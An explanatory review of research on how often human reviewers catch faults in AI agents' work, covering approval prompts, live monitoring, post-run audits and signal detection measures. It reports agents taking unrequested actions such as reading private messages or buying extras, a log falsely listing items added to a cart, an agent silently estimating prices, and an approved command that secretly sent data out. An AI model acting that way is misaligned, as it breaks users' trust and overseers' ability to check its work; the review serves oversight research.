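# How Much Human Reviewers Catch When AI Systems Show Their Intermediate Decisions

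## What a human reviewer of an AI agent is asked to do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Unlike a chatbot that returns one answer to one question, an agent may open forty web pages, edit a dozen files and send a message before its user looks at the screen again. At any step, it may make a mistake such as buying the wrong ticket, deleting a file that somebody needed, or obeying instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. Developers and regulators count on people to notice these mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when the risks call for it.

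To make monitoring possible, agents usually show a record of their work, which researchers often call a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the browser agent Magentic-UI, lists the usual contents: the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds the tools the agent selects and the arguments it passes to them, such as a file name or a payment amount. Many agents also display written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before its answer or action. This text may not reflect what determined the action.

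An invented example will make this concrete. The owner of a small online shop tells an agent to refund every customer in the March complaints sheet whom the shop charged twice, and to send an email when the job is done. The record might look like this:

1. Plan: open the sheet, find the double charges, check the payments, refund the extra charge, email the owner.
2. Tool call: open the complaints sheet. Result: 41 complaints, three about double charges (orders 1182, 1207 and 1260).
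3. Written reasoning: "Three customers report a double charge. I should check the payments before refunding anything."
4. Tool call: look up payments. Result: order 1182, two charges of $40; order 1207, two charges of $65; order 1260, two charges of $90 and one refund of $90 on 28 March.
5. Tool call: refund $40, $65 and $90. Result: three refunds issued.
6. Email to the owner: "Done. I have refunded the three customers who reported a double charge."

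A fault here means a step or result that is wrong, harmful or outside what the user asked for. In this example, the fault is in step 5. The shop had already returned the extra $90 on order 1260, so the agent has now sent another $90 that the customer was not owed. All the evidence for this is in step 4. The plan is sensible, the reasoning is careful, and everything in the email is true.

### Before, during and after

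A person can review this work at three different moments, and the job changes with the moment.

Before step 5 runs, the software can stop and show an approval prompt, which asks the owner to allow or refuse one proposed action. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, showed a prompt before running commands or modifying files, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let users set limits on what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write policies for it. Prompts are attractive because the action hasn't happened yet and refusing it does little harm. But the reviewer sees one action with very little context. A shop owner asked "Refund $40, $65 and $90?" would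 have no reason to object without scrolling back to the payment lookup.

The reviewer also depends on the agent to show the prompt. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as purchases and emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests the agent did so for 91% of relevant actions, which the company considers an underestimate, and for 100% of financial transactions. A refund would therefore very probably have triggered a prompt. Some less serious actions would have gone ahead without one, and reviewing prompts carefully can't catch those.

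Approval prompts are also becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would take over most approval decisions on several of its plans. The check allows or blocks an action, and the user returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. For those users, any remaining human review mostly has to happen during or after the run.

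The second option is to watch the agent as it runs. Magentic-UI shows a live view of the browser and lets the user take over at any point. The ChatGPT agent has a "Watch Mode" for sensitive settings such as email or bank accounts, which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. The user can also pause or stop the agent at any time, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. A watcher has context that an approval prompt lacks, because the payment lookup appears on screen shortly before the refund, but the watcher must be looking at that moment and read fast. Experienced users seem to move toward watching. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study by Anthropic, they stop approving each step and interrupt more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder reported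 that even among new users, about 20% of sessions run with every action approved automatically.

The owner can also audit the record after the run is over. There is time to read the whole record, but the $90 is already gone. Even so, eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running, do something else, and come back to review. Unlike review at the other two moments, an audit may also prevent similar refunds in later runs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many runs over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system.

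In all three cases, the reviewer is often the user, who has other work to do. Mitchell and colleagues emphasize that the person who wants the task finished must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and anticipate its possible consequences.

### The argument for a readable record

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. In the refund example, a reviewer who read only the closing email would not see the fault. These limits are a reason to value legibility, meaning how easily a person can follow a record. OpenAI's guidance on governing agents, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, treats the legibility of agent activity as a critical practice.

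The thought is that if people can follow what an agent does, they will stop it when it goes wrong. Regulators have begun to doubt that this follows. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in a briefing on automated decisions (EDPS (2025)), warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Spelled out, the argument for legibility needs five premises:

1. The record contains evidence of the fault.
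2. The reviewer looks at that evidence.
3. The reviewer recognises it as a fault.
4. The reviewer acts on it.
5. The reviewer keeps doing so at the volume the agent produces.

If any one of the five premises is false, the fault gets through. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar list from the general literature on oversight: relevant information must be available, overseers must detect it and interpret it correctly, they must be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. They treat workload as affecting several of these conditions, but for agents it deserves its own premise because there is so much to review.

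The refund record satisfies the premise about evidence, but not every record does. One participant in the Magentic-UI study asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The text log falsely listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the live browser view showed only two. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a record lists what an agent did and not the pages it never consulted. When the same agent had to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, it usually failed because it never scrolled down to the appetizer section.

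Whether the reviewer looks in the right place depends on how much there is to read. Six steps are manageable, but a real run may fill many screens with reasoning, tool calls and results, most of it correct and much of it repetitive. The important detail can be half a line long, like the refund on 28 March.

A reviewer can look at a step without recognizing the fault, for example by reading "one refund of $90" and not connecting it with the step that follows. People also sometimes disagree about what a fault is. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, so a list of forbidden commands cannot settle it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for risk reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which is only moderate agreement on a scale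 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of what looks like poor detection may therefore be disagreement about the standard, so a study of detection needs faults on which nearly everyone would agree.

Gaube and colleagues point out that reviewers need authority, skill and willingness to act. They must also act while it can still make a difference. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Examples are an employee who notices the third refund but isn't allowed to stop the agent, and an owner who finds the refund a month later.

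According to Wang and colleagues, a single request such as "refactor the authentication module" can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service. *Oversight Has a Capacity* opens with two imaginary guards. One passes five actions a day to its human reviewer, and the other passes five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because the reviewer's attention runs out.

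Modest losses at each stage compound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a record contains evidence of a given fault with probability 0.95, that the reviewer looks at it with probability 0.80, recognises it with probability 0.85 and acts with probability 0.95, and that with probability 0.80 the reviewer is still working to that standard when this record comes up. Each figure is conditional on the ones before it, and a reviewer who has stopped reading counts as catching nothing, which is a little harsh. The product is

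0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.49.

About half the faults get through, even though none of the five numbers looks alarming on its own. The five would have to average about 0.99 for the whole chain to reach 0.95.

This framework multiplies five fractions, which tends to give a low total, and it leaves out second chances. If another person with the same abilities reads the same record independently, the total rises from 0.49 to about 0.73. No number of extra readers can lift it above 0.95, because they all depend on the same evidence. Two readers also aren't usually independent, since both can easily miss a half-line buried in a long result. With these figures, raising one of the 0.80s to 0.95 brings the total to 0.58, while perfecting the record brings it only to 0.52. Other starting figures could reverse that order, so measured values matter.

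### Measuring a reviewer

The product of the five probabilities is a catch rate, the share of faulty steps that reviewers flag or block. The share of sound steps that they flag or block is the false alarm rate. Both terms are part of signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s to describe decisions made on noisy evidence. Researchers have since applied it to radiologists, juries and factory inspectors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed the theory as a framework for people who oversee AI. It can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, provided that somebody first chooses a standard of fairness. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, a study from TU Dresden, used the theory in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted.

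The theory supposes that every step a reviewer inspects produces some degree of suspicion. Faulty steps produce more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap: some sound steps look odd, and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. Two separate quantities then determine the results. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the reviewer tells faulty from sound steps, whatever their readiness to object. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. The formulas are

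d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Spreadsheets have a function for it. A d' of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty steps from sound ones at all. A positive c means reluctance to object and a negative c means readiness to object.

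In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) works through two cases that apply easily to reviewing an AI agent's steps. Three hypothetical reviewers each judge 100 faulty and 100 sound steps. Reviewers A and B have the rates in Wixted's example, and C's rates mirror B's.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Correct overall | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 2 | 0 |
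| B | 98% | 50% | 74% | about 2 | about −1 |
| C | 50% | 2% | 74% | about 2 | about +1 |

All three reviewers are equally good at telling faulty steps from sound ones. B has the highest catch rate and C the lowest only because they differ in how readily they object. This matters because changing how readily a reviewer objects takes a different remedy from improving their ability to spot faults. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recounts that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that they used different criteria, which sharper eyesight would not have done much to fix. The profession responded by instructing radiologists to examine every X-ray with a low threshold first, then re-examine the positives with a high one.

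A catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer tells faulty steps from sound ones. A reviewer who refuses everything catches 100% of faults but also blocks 100% of sound steps, so the shop's customers never get their refunds. The formulas for d' and c don't work directly in this case because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 100% on 100 items with 99.5%, which gives a d' of exactly 0, meaning no ability to discriminate, and a c of about −2.6, meaning a very strong tendency to object.

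Something similar has happened with automated reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. They varied how detailed an account of the work came with each recommendation. The pooled catch rate never fell below 99%, so it did not show that the worst of the five models came to reject nearly every correct recommendation. That model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed.

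When faults are rare, even a reviewer with a respectable false alarm rate stops many sound steps for each faulty one caught. If 10 steps in 1,000 are faulty, reviewer A stops about 158 sound steps to catch 8 faulty ones. Rarity also changes how people search.

The formula for d' assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound steps, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d' shifts with the criterion, and reviewers' confidence ratings give a sounder measure than yes-or-no answers. A more common problem in work on agents is that the false alarm rate goes unreported. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them blocked it. The company did not report how often the same testers refused harmless commands.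 If they refused 13.6% of those too, their d' was 0 and they were blocking at random. If they refused 3%, which is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users turn down in ordinary work, their d' was about 0.8. If they refused one in a thousand, it was about 2, as good as reviewer A's, and they let the dangerous commands through because they were extremely reluctant to object.

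## How often people stop a harmful action at an approval prompt

The 13.6% figure comes from the August 2026 post in which Anthropic announced that its automated check would be the default. The company used a research vendor to hire testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced a real one on the screen, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

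Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (14%) blocked the command and 910 approved it. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. With a sample this large, chance would shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubts must be about the study's design.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point. The difference between testers may not be due to fatigue, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate,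 because even the testers who had answered few prompts let about five in six dangerous commands through.

### What the experiment supports

The testers had nothing of their own to protect. A developer who runs an agent on a disposable machine can reasonably approve a command that would be reckless on a company server. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that their permission decisions depend on the environment the agent runs in, as well as on the risk of the action and whether it fits the task. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore reflect a correct belief that nothing was at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, which would raise the catch rate. I expect the artificial setting to lower the catch rate on balance, but nobody has measured by how much.

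The post says little about the testers. Anthropic's chart caption calls them "paid developers", which suggests that most could read a shell command, but the company does not report asking them afterwards whether they recognised this one as dangerous. Their answers would have distinguished testers who misjudged the command from those who never read it.

The comparison with the automated check is also uneven, because we have a false alarm rate for the check but not for the human testers. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, and it blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. These results show that the check can tell dangerous actions from safe ones, but we don't know whether the testers can.

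Anthropic also had a product change to justify, because it wanted agents to run longer without interruption. It reported that the check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tried. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although an outside vendor did record the approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and in an earlier post it called the check "arguably a regression" for users who approve every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict that, because it measured how typical paid testers behave, not how well a careful person can do.

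### Approvals in ordinary work

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* put the figure at 93% and said that users pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers miss harmful actions. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A rising rate is also ambiguous, since agents may have improved or the mix of prompts may have changed. The same ambiguity affects code review, where *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the approval rate for agents' code rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience.

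Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely than single commands, which may well be right, because a plan is written in prose and arrives before the work has started. But people turn down plans for many reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring another way to organise the code, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful actions. It is still evidence against the idea that users will approve anything.

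Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

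This comparison is observational. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. Some also had rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, so the harmful action may have run without anyone's approval.

Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it may not hold for all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags nearly every session with serious harm, but also many harmless ones. If it flags sessions under the automated check more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, then serious harm is more common across all automated sessions than across all manual ones, even though it is less common among the flagged ones. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The result is consistent with the experiment, but adds less support than the size of the gap suggests.

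### When an agent exceeds its instructions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study from the same month, reports a much higher catch rate. Its participants were 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

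In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. They denied 142 of 238 unrequested actions, or about 60%, and about 6% of the actions that the task required. Pooled over the group, those rates give a d' of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means people distinguished unrequested actions from required ones fairly well but were somewhat reluctant to object.

Some of the seven actions were more objectionable than others. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would consider helpful. Only seven people let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the catch rate rises to 68%. Some of the remaining approvals were probably deliberate, because a person may decide that $12 of travel insurance is a good idea. Yan measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, not whether they would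 stop a clearly dangerous action.

Another 35 people set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information), they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group stopped 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 40%. After adjustment, its catch rate was 20 percentage points below that of the people who approved each action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. Yan had added some participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but the difference was just as large without them.

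The rules failed mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the actions back to them as prompts. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically because a rule allowed them. Choosing "ask" was often sensible, since a ban on spending money, for example, would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. That reason does not apply to private information, because every action involving it in the simulation was unrequested, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

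The reason they approved so much once the prompts appeared is less clear. Selection partly explains it, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which left more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group when every route is counted, compared with 40% with per-action approval. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the study could not test this. Some of them also went against views they had stated before the simulation. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for kinds of action they had said the assistant should never take.

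### Why the catch rates differ so much

Two other sources are relevant to the gap between 13.6% and 60%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval interfaces on 80 volunteers. The 20 who used a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. It is not an academic study, and anyone could play, but the game used the same kind of raw commands that developers see.

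| Source | Reviewers | Faulty share of prompts | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% | Not reported overall |

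The most obvious difference between the studies is how often the prompts were faulty. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, while at least a third of the prompts in the other studies were faulty. People who keep finding faults have good reason to keep looking, and they may also object on less evidence. That lower threshold could in principle explain the entire gap, but there is no way to check without knowing how often Anthropic's testers rejected safe commands.

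Prevalence does not explain the differences among the other studies, however. Hossain and colleagues had the highest share of unsafe requests but a lower catch rate than Yan. Prevalence does not explain the differences between Yan's groups either. In a third group, an automated reviewer passed only doubtful actions to the participants, so 70% of their prompts concerned unrequested actions. They stopped 54% of these, a slightly lower rate than in the group where unrequested actions made up 39% of prompts.

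Yan's participants also had a preview of what to look for. Before the simulation, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five described actions that nobody had asked for: buying an optional extra, posting a public update, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts and reading private messages. Six of the seven unrequested actions in the simulation closely matched one of these. The exception, the call to the airport, was the action people approved most often. That may be simply because the call was harmless, but the preview probably helped people stop the other six. Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers two practice trials, and the game warned its players about threats.

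Anthropic's testers had no such warning. Leaving people unprepared can have a large effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

The prompt's wording may also affect how often people stop a harmful action. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and put the technical name behind an information button. Coding agents often show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 31 of 290 incident reports, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command that players of the game missed most often, "npm run analyze", looks like a routine request to run a project's own script, but the script sent data to an outside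 server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log displayed the script's contents just above the prompt.

Plain wording helps only if the danger is in the action described. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a short description of the action gives no reason to refuse. This probably explains some of the low catch rate in their study, and prompts that showed more of the history did better.

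Failure to recognise danger is a poor explanation for Anthropic's result, because the company chose clearly dangerous commands. The nearest equivalent in the game is obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. Players saw these in raw form, under time pressure, and still caught 88% of them. They were also quick to object in general, and 45% of the time they blocked a harmless command that clears old build files. But the result suggests that people with some interest in programming can recognise an obviously dangerous command when they are looking for one.

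In the game, and in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, participants only had to judge the agent's actions. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. For Anthropic's testers, each prompt interrupted a coding task, as it does for most people who use a coding agent. Their 13.6% catch rate is therefore the more relevant figure for everyday approval of coding commands, despite the artificial environment. Rerunning the testers' experiment with a dangerous command in every third prompt would show how much of the shortfall comes from such commands being rare. If the catch rate then rose close to the game's 88%, most testers must have been able to recognise the danger all along.

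## How often people find faults in an agent's record or finished work

Someone reviewing a finished run, unlike someone answering an approval prompt, can take their time and compare the result with the request. When researchers asked people to judge finished work this way, the reviewers caught roughly 40% to 65% of the faults. People who were using an agent to get something else done and had seen only a general disclaimer about the risks noticed problems far less often.

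### The price of an aquarium ticket

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of the browser agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, to imitate how people would use it at work. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

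The saving is four times the price of the family's daily tickets, minus the cost of the passes. This is easy to calculate, but the prices are hard to find. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. If it guessed a daily ticket $5 too high, the saving would come out $20 too high, because the family goes four times. The answer is a single dollar figure, so a reader can't tell from it whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or made it up.

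Three of the six affected participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three found the correct answer. With only six people, the true rate of noticing could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 88%.

The agent also made choices nobody had asked it to make. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer, even though the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified something else.

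### Three ways to summarise a run

The full record was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried shorter displays in a second study. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs. The researchers took questions with a definite answer from AssistantBench, a collection of web research tasks, and wrote the summaries by hand.

One display was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short written justification with citations, in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The last was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full record stayed on screen beside each one. Participants could say that the answer was correct or incorrect, or that they had too little information to confirm it.

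Reviewers caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart (9 of 23 judgements), 52% with the citations (12 of 23) and 65% with the checklist (15 of 23).

Each display came with its own questions, so these results do not rank the displays. One wrong answer in the checklist group stated that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park offered classes before 7 a.m. The park is in Manhattan, so a reader might doubt that claim without opening the record. One wrong answer in the flowchart group was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files, which few people would doubt on sight. The researchers also marked the groups differently, accepting "insufficient information" as a catch for both wrong answers in the citation group but for only one in each of the other groups.

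People also worked harder with the checklist. They spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with seven with the flowchart, and consulted the full record eight times across the study, compared with four. Some complained that the checklist was disconnected from what the agent had done, but that disconnection may have helped by leading them to check the evidence.

### How a reasonable process persuades people

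Half of the participants in the second study defended a wrong answer by saying the agent had approached the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. Another believed the result because the steps seemed to follow logically from the plan.

A sensible procedure can still produce a wrong answer. The right way to answer the aquarium question is to find the ticket prices, multiply by four, and subtract the cost of the passes, but the answer may be wrong if the agent guesses a price. A flowchart of the run would look the same whether the agent found all the prices or guessed one. An outline like this is better for spotting missing steps. For a question about Yellowstone hikes recommended by at least three people with children, one participant saw from the flow of decisions that the agent had never checked whether the hike reviewers had children.

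A reasonable process is still some evidence that the answer is right. How much depends on how often wrong runs look reasonable too. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of correct runs and 85% of wrong ones follow a plausible plan. A reviewer who starts out thinking that the answer has a 50% chance of being right should then move to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

That is a very small change. If an agent writes a fluent plan for every task, the two percentages get closer together, and the reviewer learns even less from the plan.

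Supporting evidence had a similar effect. Four participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed sources for those answers. One explained that the display included all the information they would have relied on. Others didn't open every screenshot, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. The summaries also repeated the agent's mistakes, because the researchers based them on the agent's account. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist did too.

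Developers describe the same habit in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 from one company. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, and one said of the steps in between, "I don't care what it does." Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the changes. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". The interviews don't measure how many faults developers catch, and at least one developer did read and approve every line of serious code. These shortcuts save a lot of time when an agent produces more code than anyone wants to read. But an agent writes its plan before it does the work, so the plan can't show what went wrong afterward.

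### A better display, and more confidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Green ticks, yellow question marks and red crosses showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a copy of the original display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

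Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements correct) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The paper doesn't list these counts, but its averages are precise enough to work them out. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Agent's answer and participant's verdict | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13 judgements, confidence 3.54 | 13 judgements, confidence 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 judgements, confidence 3.64 | 11 judgements, confidence 4.82 |
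| Correct, accepted | 22 judgements, confidence 5.05 | 24 judgements, confidence 4.71 |
| Correct, rejected | 2 judgements, confidence 1.50 | None |

The catch rate was 54% with either display. Accuracy rose only because people accepted two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected. With the original display, the rates give a d' of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 0.6, close to the figures for Yan's participants when they approved or denied actions one at a time.

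The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than of the correct ones (5.05), and an employer could have used that difference to decide which approvals to recheck. With the new display, people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) as of the correct ones (4.71).

These averages are based on 11 wrongly accepted answers per display. Confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rise was caused by the green ticks, which were prominent and sometimes wrong. People who caught a wrong answer seemed to do so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

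Participants tended to check the parts where right and wrong were clear-cut. Nine of the twelve participants checked calculations, and several compared the screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere in the run. In a question about ticket prices, for example, the multiplication can be correct even if one of the prices is wrong.

Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, so they hardly depended on the display. This may have hidden a real difference between the two conditions, and it probably raised both catch rates above what ordinary use would produce. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, and an agent saves no time if people have to redo all its work. The interval around the accuracy result runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so a useful improvement is also still possible.

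Employees of a large technology firm filled all 36 participant slots in the three studies, and most or all of them were already familiar with agents. The general public might find fewer faults. The second study used runs by GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, both of which are now old. Newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to see, so people won't necessarily catch a larger share of them.

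A larger experiment on a narrower task had a similar result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. Programmers test functions with assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error unless some condition holds. Each participant judged whether ten assertions written by a language model were correct. They were right on 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones (a d' of about 0.6). Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

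Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. The percentages are for single-line assertions, so they don't apply directly to agents' records, which may fill many screens. Still, the study supports the earlier finding, from a dozen employees of one firm, that people feel as sure when they are wrong as when they are right.

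### Silent and visible defects

In software, faults that automated checks detect can be separated from faults they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, such as returning nothing, which made the automated checks fail and produced a comment identifying the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

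Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. This shows how much they relied on failed checks to find defects, since no check flagged the silent ones. There is no comparable catch rate for the visible defects, because nobody could hand in a task until the checks passed. The study therefore doesn't show how many people would have ignored a failed check if they had been free to.

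People had little sense of which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was also more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, because someone who always reported checking thoroughly didn't necessarily check more than other people.

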